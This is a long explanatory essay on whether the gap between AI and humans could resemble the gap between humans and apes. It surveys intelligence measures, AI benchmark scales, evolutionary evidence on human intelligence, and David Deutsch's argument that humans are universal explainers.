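Inherited knowledge alone can't explain the gap that has accumulated between humans and apes, because apes who get access to human knowledge absorb very little of it. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) spent three years and eight months teaching six chimpanzees to put the numerals from 1 to 19 in order, with each chimpanzee taking part on at least 477 days. One of them, Pal, learned to order two-digit numerals perfectly, but most children go far beyond this in their first years at school. The ability to absorb what others know is a property of the individual brain, and tests on toddlers measure only its early stages.

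### Which gap to compare with AI

AI systems train on text that people wrote, so they start with much of the knowledge humans have accumulated, as does a physicist with a good library. We therefore shouldn't judge how much better an AI thinks than a person by the gap between apes and humans with all their accumulated knowledge, because that gap includes thousands of years of knowledge that apes lack entirely. Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the step from no accumulated knowledge to some can happen only once.

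The toddlers' scores aren't the right measure either, because Herrmann and colleagues chose children who had absorbed as little as possible. The fairest comparison would be between a human and a chimpanzee who had received the same teaching for twenty years. Judging by the results in Kyoto, the gap between them would be very large, but smaller than the gap between a physicist and a wild chimpanzee.

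Tim Urban's example of the chimpanzee and the skyscraper combines both gaps. The chimpanzee can't grasp that anybody built the skyscraper because of a difference between individual minds. The skyscraper exists because of accumulated knowledge, since no human could design one without inheriting a great deal of engineering. A superintelligence might design a much better tower, but we would at least know what a building is.

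An AI can also train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it might beat every individual human through breadth of knowledge alone. This advantage mostly disappears when the AI is compared with humanity as a whole, because humans wrote the text.

The gap in accumulated knowledge could become the right comparison later, if AI systems made discoveries faster than people could study them. Computers can copy files without loss, so these systems would be like a group that passes on 100% of its techniques, and their knowledge would grow as long as they kept inventing. Humans might then lack most of what was known, as chimpanzees do today. But unlike chimpanzees, who can't read our books, people could probably read at least some of what the AIs wrote.

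## Attempts to measure apes, humans and machines on one scale

The tasks Herrmann and colleagues gave apes and toddlers are too easy for adults, and most tests of AI systems are written questions, which no ape can read. Researchers have tried to build a common scale for apes, humans and machines from a mathematical definition of intelligence, from simple games that any creature or program could play, and from statistics that combine many tests. None of these attempts has yet produced a trustworthy comparison.

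### Why IQ runs out

An IQ score shows only where someone ranks in a population, so the scale ends at the highest-ranked person. Among eight billion people, that person would have an IQ of about 195.

An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average. If we extend the bell curve that far, about one person in 10^784 would score that high, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so "IQ 1,000" has no defined meaning. A new definition could give it one, such as a 2026 proposal that IQ tracks the logarithm of computing power, but that would be a different scale with the same name. The bottom of the scale has the same problem, because an ape would come last in any sample of human adults, and its rank wouldn't show how far behind it was.

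IQ tests also measure something different in machines. People who are good at continuing number series tend to be good at many other things, but a program written to continue number series may not be good at anything else. The computer scientist David Dowe helped write a fairly simple program of this kind in 2003. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) argued against judging machines by their skill at specific tasks.

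### A formula for intelligence

A scale that doesn't depend on people has to define intelligence some other way. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far, such as a program, a chimpanzee or a person pressing buttons.
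- **μ** is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that responds to the agent's actions and hands out rewards. A computer must be able to simulate it.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A trillion random digits have high complexity.
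- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth and one of 20 bits about a millionth.
- **Σ** means adding up the weighted rewards over all such environments, of which there are infinitely many.
- **Υ(π)** is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Agents that prefer simple explanations score higher under these weights. When people see 2, 4, 6, 8, they expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests count 10 as the right answer because it follows from the simpler rule.

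The results are sensible for simple cases. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does the chess computer Deep Blue, because it can act in only one environment, chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would beat it. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment it might be in and every way events might unfold.

The definition of universal intelligence doesn't refer to humans, so in principle it could rank apes, people and superintelligences. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on finding the shortest program that produces each environment. To be sure a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those run forever, with no general method for identifying which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*,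 worked on a version that a computer could estimate, and noted that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

A deeper problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to write it. Changing the language changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Each extra bit halves a weight in the formula, so a translator of only 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter thought the choice of language hardly mattered, because the change in complexity is bounded.

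Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores. We can choose one that puts 99.9% of the total weight on a single environment, where one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings nothing. Every agent that happens to make the right first choice then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. Using a related construction, they proved that any strategy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, comes out as almost maximally intelligent on some reference machine, while AIXI can come out as almost the worst.

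Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Without such a definition, the relative size of the human–ape and AI–human gaps could depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

Even with a natural reference machine, the formula would probably give a superintelligence a score close to ours. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. A superintelligence's main advantage over people would presumably be in complicated environments, such as a chemical industry or an unsolved problem in mathematics, and these would barely affect the total.

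### Games that anyone or anything could play

In 2010 Dowe and the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo proposed a practical test based on similar ideas. They replaced the infinite set of environments with a finite sample, used approximations of complexity that a computer can calculate, and took account of time. The test was meant for every kind of subject, and its difficulty would adapt to the one taking it. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) criticized every existing test for lacking either a mathematical foundation or the ability to test humans, animals and machines alike.

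Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, had already tried a simplified version without the adaptive difficulty. The player moves around a small network of three to nine cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, also move around it, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good leaves rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves penalties. The player doesn't know which is which, and has to work out which one is Good and learn to follow it. Average scores range from −1 to 1, and a player who moves at random can expect 0.

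Twenty researchers, teachers and doctoral students from a university department played seven rounds each, for a total of 350 moves. The symbols on the screen were neutral, with no skull and crossbones for Evil, so that people couldn't use what they already knew. Their opponent was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation. The people scored 0.237 on average and Q-learning scored 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

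A short Q-learning program scored about the same as university researchers on the test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent" and concluded that the test had missed the real difference. They had tuned the program's settings to this kind of game by trying 400 combinations, and had tested only 20 people. But they mainly blamed the environments, which were too simple to reward building on earlier knowledge or dealing with others. They warned that a test could work well for humans and for machines and still fail to put both on the same scale.

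The tie resembles the one between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks. In both cases, people lost their lead when the tasks left little room for language, teaching or prior learning. A test that removes these advantages to be fair may also remove most of what we want to measure. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggested testing children and apes in the same way, but this experiment included neither.

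Animal-AI, which Hernández-Orallo helped to develop, is a simulated arena in which a program controls a small creature looking for food. Its tests come from animal experiments and include going round a transparent barrier and remembering where food disappeared. In an early comparison, children aged six to ten clearly beat the best programs then available on tests involving detours and hidden objects.

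Psychologists have decades of results from real animals on puzzles like those in Animal-AI, which makes it a promising way to compare animals with machines. However, reaching for a real banana is a somewhat different task for an ape than steering towards a coloured ball is for a program. The puzzles are also too easy to show whether anything is more intelligent than a capable adult human, so they could help to measure the gap between humans and apes but not the gap between AI and humans.

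### Scales built from AI benchmarks

Tests of AI systems have the opposite range, and they go out of date quickly. All models soon pass a benchmark, or set of test questions, that was once too hard for any of them. One solution is to combine many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes it as a set of techniques for estimating people's ability and the difficulty of questions together, from a record of who answered which questions correctly. The method rates a question as harder if mainly able people get it right, and rates people as more able if they get harder questions right.

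Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall ranking of AI models. They assumed that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. The number α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The fitting procedure finds the values that best predict all the known scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models connect them.

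The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every α. Epoch AI therefore fixed the scale of the published index by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch says a score is meaningless by itself, but in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That would make the index an interval scale, which is enough to compare two gaps.

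The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has added human results to this framework, but only a few. Apes are much harder to add, because an ape would get nothing right on a written benchmark except by guessing. Any sufficiently low value of *C* predicts a score of zero about equally well, so the human–ape gap could be any size above some minimum. A superintelligence that got full marks on everything would cause the same problem at the top of the scale. The method would then give a minimum size for each gap, but no way to tell which gap was larger.

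Researchers could try to connect apes to AI systems through children. Toddlers can take the same tests as chimpanzees, older children the same tests as toddlers, and adults the same tests as AI systems. But this method assumes that a single number captures each participant's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't true even of AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one involving images. The assumption would fail much more badly for apes, because chimpanzees easily beat toddlers at using a stick but lost badly at copying a solution, and no single number for each species could predict both results.

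It is also unclear whether the index has equal steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can only rank systems, because a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse. The equal steps in Epoch's index come from the S-shaped curve, which Ho and colleagues chose largely for simplicity.

The same progress looks very different on another measure, the time horizon, which comes from the research organisation METR. It is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained a steady 0.55 units of capability a year, which by their conversion was equivalent to multiplying the time horizon by about 7.6 every year. So a graph of AI progress could show a straight line in capability units or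 exponential growth in the time horizon. The time horizon is at least tied to an outside quantity, hours of human work, but nobody knows how to express an ape's ability in those hours.

### Scales tied to people

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces a single number with 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o, a language model, followed written guidelines to rate how much of each ability 16,108 test questions demanded, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. An AI's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

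Each scale starts at zero, for no demand, and has no upper limit. Zhou and colleagues wanted ratio scales, on which a question at level 6 would demand twice as much as one at level 3. To make steps comparable across scales, they used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*. Nearly everybody can answer a question at level 1, one person in ten at level 2, and one in 10,000 at level 5.

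The unit is therefore a tenfold change in how rare an ability is among humans, and this largely determines how large the two gaps look. A typical person would be at about level 1.3, where half of all people succeed. Everything below that, including every ape, has to fit between 0 and 1.3. A person with a one-in-a-billion ability would be at level 10, so a typical person would be more than six times as far from the best human as from no ability at all. This fits Douglas Hofstadter's view that Einstein belongs far to the right of the village idiot. But the spacing follows from the choice of unit, so it isn't evidence that he was right.

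The rule also can't be used to rank questions by difficulty above about level 11, where we wouldn't expect anyone alive to answer correctly. It is rough even at lower levels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a well-known puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds. At that level, the rule implies that only one person in a thousand should be able to solve it, but most five-year-olds can.

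### Measuring above human level

Other tests use human performance to define the maximum score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games with no instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the organisers' aim as a test that is "easy for humans, hard for AI". When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, humans could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

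The maximum score doesn't show how far above humans the model is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players lose points for using more actions than a human baseline. A player who uses fewer can get up to 115% on a single level, but the total can't exceed 100%. A system that needed slightly fewer actions than people and one that needed a tenth as many could both score 100%. Removing the limit would help only a little, since each game takes some minimum number of actions, however intelligent the player.

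GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but only 70.3% on the standard one. Whether the model matches the human baseline or falls well short of it therefore depends on the test setup. Researchers face a similar problem when they compare apes tested in cages with children tested sitting next to a parent.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, describes a test whose questions can be too hard for any human or existing AI. The questions are lists to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which follows the Mediterranean coast clockwise. An AI writes each question by choosing a rule and generating the list from it, so it has the answer without solving the problem. A weak AI can therefore set questions for a much stronger one.

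Hernández-Orallo measures the difficulty of a question in bits, using a small language model as the reference machine. If this model can continue the list without help, the difficulty is close to zero. Otherwise, the difficulty is the information in a hint that lets the model succeed, plus the base-two logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes. A hint contains more information if its wording is more surprising. Hernández-Orallo looks for the hint that gives the smallest total. Each extra bit roughly doubles the size of the search needed to find the answer.

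Of 151 questions, 51 passed all the checks with the main reference model. Twelve AI models then tried these 51 and generally did worse on the ones rated harder (a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success). The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an estimated success rate below one in three on questions above 190 bits. The hardest question was at about 380 bits, so the test could also measure stronger models, although it has few questions at that level.

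Hernández-Orallo also checked whether bits behave like a ratio scale. If they do, changing the reference model should multiply every AI's ability by the same factor, as changing from kilograms to pounds multiplies every weight. This was roughly true across three reference models. Abilities measured with the weakest model were about 1.46 times those measured with the main one, and there was no clear sign that the zero point had shifted.

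This is the best evidence so far that a scale for machines could have a true zero. It only partly answers Leike and Hutter's objection, because all three reference models learned from similar human text, and a very different model might give different results. A true zero also wouldn't settle what "twice as able" means. Measured in bits, a 380-bit question is twice as difficult as a 190-bit one, but it requires a search 2^190 times as large. No humans or apes took the test. Apes can't read it, and people would fail many questions because they didn't know the facts, however well they reasoned.

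### Choosing a scale

Suppose all these problems were solved and we had a task that was fair to everyone. An ape succeeds at it 0.1% of the time, a human 50% and an AI 99.9%. There are still several ways to compare the gaps:

| Measure | Human–ape gap | AI–human gap |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Difference in log-odds | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Ratio of success rates | 500 | 2 |
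| Ratio of failure rates | 2 | 500 |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 1 to 999 for the ape, 1 to 1 for the human and 999 to 1 for the AI. The log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds, are −6.9, 0 and 6.9. Depending on the row, the two gaps are equal, the human–ape gap is far larger, or the AI–human gap is far larger.

Percentage points and log-odds give the same result here only because the numbers are symmetrical. If the ape still succeeded 0.1% of the time, but the human succeeded 90% of the time and the AI 99.9999%, the human–ape gap would be about nine times the AI–human gap in percentage points (89.9 against 10) but smaller in log-odds (9.1 against 11.6).

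We could choose which row to use by what we want from the task, but not by testing the ape, the human and the AI more carefully on it. If we can easily make many attempts and need only one success, as in looking for a chemical that kills a particular germ, the ratio of success rates matters. The ape needs 1,000 attempts on average, the human two and the AI about one, so replacing the ape with the human saves 998 attempts and replacing the human with the AI saves about one more. If one failure is a disaster, as in landing an airliner, the ratio of failure rates matters. On average, the ape would crash on about its first landing, the human on about the second and the AI on about the thousandth. If every success earns the same fee, percentage points give the difference in income, and the two gaps are equal.

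Log-odds need a different justification, which is that the gaps between participants may stay the same from task to task. Suppose the human succeeds only 0.1% of the time on a harder task. If the gaps in log-odds stay at 6.9, the AI will succeed 50% of the time and the ape about once in a million attempts. In percentage points, the human–ape gap has shrunk from 49.9 to 0.1, although neither has changed. A measure that stays constant across tasks is more likely to describe the minds than the tasks. This is the main attraction of item response theory, and of the Elo ratings used in chess, which rest on a similar idea. We can test whether the gaps stay constant by giving the same participants many tasks.

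But even if they do, the steps might not be equal. If we use the odds themselves as the measure of ability, the ape scores about 0.001, the human 1 and the AI 999. The predictions about who will succeed at what stay exactly the same, but the human–ape gap is now about 1 and the AI–human gap is 998.

There is a physical reason to prefer one set of numbers for weight. Two one-kilogram bags balance a two-kilogram bag, so adding the numbers corresponds to putting the bags together. Nobody has found a way to combine two minds that adds their intelligence like this. The nearest substitute is to tie ability to an outside quantity that adds up, such as hours of work or amount of computation. This gives a definite answer, but only about that quantity.

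For some tasks, the same gap is larger in all four rows of the table, so there is no need to choose between them. If an ape succeeds at a task 0.5% of the time, a human 1% and an AI 99%, the AI–human gap is larger. Multiplying two long numbers in a second is a task of this kind. If the ape succeeds 1% of the time, the human 99% and the AI 99.5%, the human–ape gap is larger. Following simple spoken instructions may be a task of this kind. An overall comparison would still require deciding how much each task counts, which Legg and Hutter intended the term 2^(−K(μ)) to do.

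## Evolutionary evidence that humans are the least intelligent species able to build a civilization

No test yet puts apes, humans and machines on one scale, but human evolution may offer evidence about whether greater intelligence is possible. Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thought we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were especially well suited to it. If he is right, human intelligence is close to the minimum needed to start such a civilization, and it would be an odd coincidence if it were also close to the maximum possible.

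### Slow genes and fast culture

The argument depends on civilization having developed much faster than brains evolve. According to the Technically Exists blog post *How intelligent are we?* (2018), the brains of rat-like animals took about 50 million years to evolve into the brains of chimpanzees. Our own ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago. The development of civilization, from the first farms to computers, took place within the last 12,000 years. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* makes a similar comparison for the spread of humans around the world and attributes the difference in speed to culture.

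So when a species first becomes intelligent enough to start a civilization, it will have cities and universities long before its genes have changed much. If our ancestors' intelligence rose at a steady rate over those seven million years, from about a chimpanzee's level to ours, the 12,000 years since farming began would account for about 0.2% of the human–ape gap. If our ancestors crossed the threshold for civilization just before they began to farm, we would be above it by only that much.

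### Why farming came so late

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and did not farm for the first 96% of that time. Either people became intelligent enough to farm only near the end of that period, or something other than intelligence held them back.

The first explanation doesn't easily explain why farming began in so many places. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and elsewhere began farming independently, all within the last 12,000 years, although their ancestors had lived apart for tens of thousands of years. It seems unlikely that they all happened to evolve past the same threshold at about the same time.

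Almost everyone alive descends from a population that lived about 70,000 years ago. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *David Reich*, the Harvard geneticist David Reich argues that those people must already have had the mental abilities that farming requires, because their descendants on several continents all developed farming. He calls the delay before farming began "a very long fuse". The abilities may be much older, since the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa separated from other groups 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, and Khoisan people can go to college like anyone else.

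The best-supported explanation for the delay is the climate. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argued that nobody could have farmed successfully during the last glacial period, which ended about 11,600 years ago. Sediments off California show that water temperature swung by about 8 °C during that period, compared with about 2 °C in the Holocene, the warm period since. The air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene, so plants grew less. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Hunter-gatherers could cope by eating whichever plants did well that year, but farmers have to commit to a few crops.

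The Natufians, who lived in the eastern Mediterranean, settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley during a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago. When the cold returned, less than two thousand years later, they went back to moving around and hunting. Farming took hold in the region once the climate had stabilized. Natufian brains can't have changed much in so short a time, so intelligence doesn't explain the changes in how they lived.

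Some archaeologists instead think food shortages during the same cold spell forced people to start planting. Phys.org's *Sediments from lake in Japan reveal stable climate led to origin of agriculture* (2021) describes this as one of the most widely supported theories, but reports evidence from a Japanese lake for the stable-climate theory. Richerson and colleagues object that about 15 similar cold spells occurred during the last glacial period and none of the others led to farming. They also reject the idea that people started farming because they had slowly filled up the land, since populations grow too quickly to explain such a long wait. A group that grew by only 0.1% a year would be more than 20,000 times as large after 10,000 years.

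### The previous warm period

If a stable climate explains when farming began, the threshold of intelligence needed for farming is harder to locate. Our ancestors could have been just above it while the climate kept them from farming, which would fit Bostrom's claim, but they could also have been far more intelligent than farming requires.

The previous warm period began about 130,000 years ago. The Climate Chronicles (2026), a podcast on climate history, describes the Holocene as in one sense just another of these warm intervals between glacial periods. As far as archaeologists can tell, nobody farmed in the previous one, and Richerson and colleagues thought it very likely that people then were neither cognitively nor culturally capable of it. If so, we have had at most about 130,000 years to evolve beyond the threshold. At a steady pace, that would be about 2% of the human–ape gap, and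 Bostrom's claim would be close to the truth.

But the climate of the previous warm period may not have been stable enough for farming. Antarctic ice records a short, sharp peak of warmth then, whereas the Holocene has stayed warm and stable for more than 11,000 years. Other records suggest that the earlier climate was stable for about 10,000 years, and Richerson and colleagues left the question open. Climate scientists have told Reich that the Holocene's stability is unusual over the past two million years. If no earlier period would have allowed farming, our ancestors could have passed the intelligence threshold for civilization at any point in those two million years. If intelligence rose at a steady pace, we could now be above that threshold by more than a quarter of the gap between humans and apes.

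*How minimal is our intelligence?*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, gives another explanation for the missed opportunity. It argues that people originally depended on fish for a fatty acid that the growing brain needs, and could spread into the Middle East only after a genetic change about 80,000 years ago let them make the acid from other food. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Homo sapiens* already lived in what is now Israel before then.

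People may also have needed time to accumulate enough knowledge. If a group's knowledge doubles every 10,000 years, and farming requires a thousand times as much as the group began with, the group needs about ten doublings, or 100,000 years. A less inventive species whose knowledge doubled every 20,000 years would need 200,000 years, but could still start farming if the climate allowed. On this view there is no sharp threshold of intelligence. A species somewhat less intelligent than ours could have built a civilization later, so humans would be the first species on Earth to build one, but not the least intelligent species able to.

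### Selection since farming began

Ancient DNA lets geneticists check whether people kept evolving after they started to farm. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Middle East over the past 18,000 years. For each of hundreds of traits, they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants that are associated with the trait today. They then looked for scores that moved in the same direction in many separate populations by more than migration and chance could explain.

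The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 SDs per 10,000 years. Almost all of the rise came before 2,000 years ago, and Reich says that selection was strongest between about 4,000 and 2,000 years ago. That is thousands of years after farming began in the Middle East, so this selection can't have made farming possible. It more likely resulted from the new way of life.

These are SDs of the score, and they don't translate directly into intelligence. If the score has a correlation of 0.3 with test results, which would be good for a score of this kind, a rise of 0.74 SDs predicts a gain of only about three IQ points. The real genetic change could be larger, since the score misses many of the relevant variants, or it could have affected a trait other than intelligence. There are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age to check against. Many of the same variants go with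 higher income, more years at school and less body fat, and Reich suggests that selection may have favoured a tendency to delay rewards, or to have fewer children and invest more in each. Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume. In Iceland over the last century, selection has acted against the variants linked to more schooling.

Abilities related to language may have changed less. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (2026) used DNA from 3,244 ancient people from the same region. A genetic score for general cognition rose over about 20,000 years, but a score based on language-related variants in parts of the genome that had evolved quickly in our ancestors stayed flat. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill improves gene discovery* (2025) reports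 no overall trend in variants linked to dyslexia over 15,000 years. If civilization mainly requires language, this fits the view that people had the necessary ability well before they farmed.

Ancient DNA complicates the argument about slow genetic change. A polygenic score can move by most of an SD in 10,000 years, and at that rate it would move by 22 SDs in 300,000. Akbari and colleagues say that selection can't have been so constant, and that the pressures on many variants have changed over time. The steady rate used above is therefore only a long-run average, and people could have moved some way past the threshold in a few tens of thousands of years if selection had favoured it. In The Debrief's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, Reich says that ancient DNA can't be used to study the period between one and two million years ago, which he considers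 the most important in human evolution.

### What holds brains back

Larger or busier brains need more energy. The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the oxygen, according to *How minimal is our intelligence?* A hunter-gatherer whose brain used more energy would have had to find more food every day, including in bad years. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains that packing in more neurons, or making them signal faster, would soon run into physical limits, because neurons communicate by noisy chemical exchanges and sending a clearer signal takes more energy.

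Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, as AISafety.info notes in an introduction to superintelligence. Humans partly get round this by doing most of their brain growth after birth, but that requires a long childhood. A child who takes two more years to mature needs food and protection for two more years, and is more likely to die before having children.

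Reich said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there is "more room at the top" for many human traits, including intelligence, but that changing them a lot would probably mean sacrificing other things. Adding up the effects of genetic variants is a poor way to find the maximum. By that method, he said, someone with the taller version of every variant that affects height would be as tall as a tall building.

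The extra food a larger brain needs and the width of the pelvis might have stopped human intelligence from rising long before anyone farmed, whereas Bostrom's argument has it still rising when culture overtook it. It would have stopped where the benefits of a slightly better brain no longer outweighed these burdens. That level needn't be anywhere near the minimum for civilization, just as the length of a peacock's tail doesn't tell us the shortest tail that would attract a mate. There could still be plenty of room above us in this case, because these biological limits don't apply to AI, and a company that wants a larger one can build another data centre.

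### Miles's ceiling

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, James Miles (2024), who writes about evolutionary theory, argues that natural intelligence can go no higher than ours anywhere in the universe. He describes two ceilings, the lower of which applies to all other animals. Cleverer primates are better at cheating each other, so they can cooperate only in small groups, and without large groups they can't develop writing, scholarship or advanced thought. Chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred.

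Our ancestors broke through when their brains became complex enough for language and shared ideas. Culture could then hold together groups of thousands of people who weren't related. But from that point on, Miles argues, natural selection had nothing left to work on, because culture now determined how people behaved. Selection for intelligence therefore stopped at the level that had made culture possible. He expects any aliens to have an average IQ of around 100. (On their own tests, they would by definition.)

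Miles's claim is compatible with Bostrom's, though the two sound opposed. If every species stops evolving as soon as it is clever enough to build a civilization, the cleverest natural species will be only just clever enough to build one. Miles's argument would also strengthen Bostrom's by explaining why our ancestors didn't evolve far beyond that threshold during the long period before civilization.

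The weak point is the claim that selection stops. Culture changes which genes are useful, but people still differ in how many children they raise, partly because of their genes. Akbari and colleagues found strong selection on hundreds of variants in the last 10,000 years, when culture was changing fastest. The anthropologist John Hawks, whose earlier work had predicted something similar, interprets the results as showing that human evolution sped up (Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*). Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution* suggests that tools and climate swings together sped up the evolution of our ancestors over the past two million years. Tools let them move into new places, and when conditions there got worse, many groups split up or died out. Selection on the score for intelligence tests has faded in the last 2,000 years,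 as Miles could point out, but it was strong for thousands of years after farming began, which contradicts his theory.

His ceiling also needn't be the same for every species. An intelligent octopus couldn't light a fire or smelt metal under water, and might have to be much cleverer than we are to build anything like a civilization.

Even if Miles were right about all living things, his ceiling wouldn't apply to machines. Natural selection favours intelligence only while it helps animals leave more offspring, whereas AI companies select for it directly and can keep doing so as long as they have the money. Miles doesn't claim that his ceiling applies to machines, but he fears that AI might lack compassion.

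### How much room

The evolutionary evidence gives us good reason to expect that minds more capable than ours are possible. Evolution did not select for the greatest possible intelligence, and human intelligence stopped rising where it did because of the timing of civilization, the disadvantages of a large brain, or both. It would be surprising if either had happened to stop it at the highest level any mind could reach.

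But we can't infer how far the range of possible intelligence extends from knowing that we are near the bottom of it. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was close to the worst machine that could carry a pilot into the air under its own power. An engineer who saw it could have been confident that better ones would follow, but couldn't have worked out from it whether any would fly faster than sound. Similarly, the range above us could be a tenth or a thousand times the size of the human–ape gap, and the evidence from fossils, farming and ancient DNA would be the same.

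## The argument that human understanding has no higher level above it

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, argues that humans are universal explainers, meaning minds that can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Other animals, he thinks, explain nothing at all. Evolution gives us reason to expect that more capable minds are possible, but if Deutsch is right, even a superintelligence that knew far more than we do and thought far faster couldn't understand anything that we couldn't. It couldn't be above us in the way that we are above chimpanzees, because the step from explaining nothing to being able to explain anything can happen only once.

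### What makes a computer universal

Deutsch's argument starts from the theory of computation. Early calculating machines mostly did one job each. Britain's wartime Colossus machines only ever broke codes. The American army wanted its ENIAC computer to work out the paths of shells, but its operators soon reprogrammed it to forecast the weather and do calculations for the hydrogen bomb, so they didn't need a new machine for each job.

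In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape according to a fixed table of rules, much as a clerk does sums on squared paper. He proved that one such machine, called a universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that other machine.

Universal machines can be very simple. Suppose a machine can only add one to a number, subtract one, and choose its next step based on whether a number is zero. It can add 3 and 4 by repeatedly subtracting one from the 3 and adding one to the 4 until the 3 reaches zero. Repeated addition gives multiplication, and longer programs made of the same steps can play chess or simulate a hurricane. A phone can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough memory and time.

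### The argument in steps

Deutsch set out his argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and has repeated it in interviews, including one with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*, and one with the writer Sam Harris, *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016). It goes roughly like this:

1. Understanding something involves processing information, and computation is the only way a physical object can process information.
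2. The human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program, including whatever program a superintelligence uses to understand things.
3. The only limits on the brain's hardware are therefore speed and memory.
4. People can extend both. They have been doing so for thousands of years with language and writing, and now do it with computers. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, the same technology can speed up human thinking.
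5. Humans also have the right software, because they can create explanations, and a mind that can do this at all can do it without limit.
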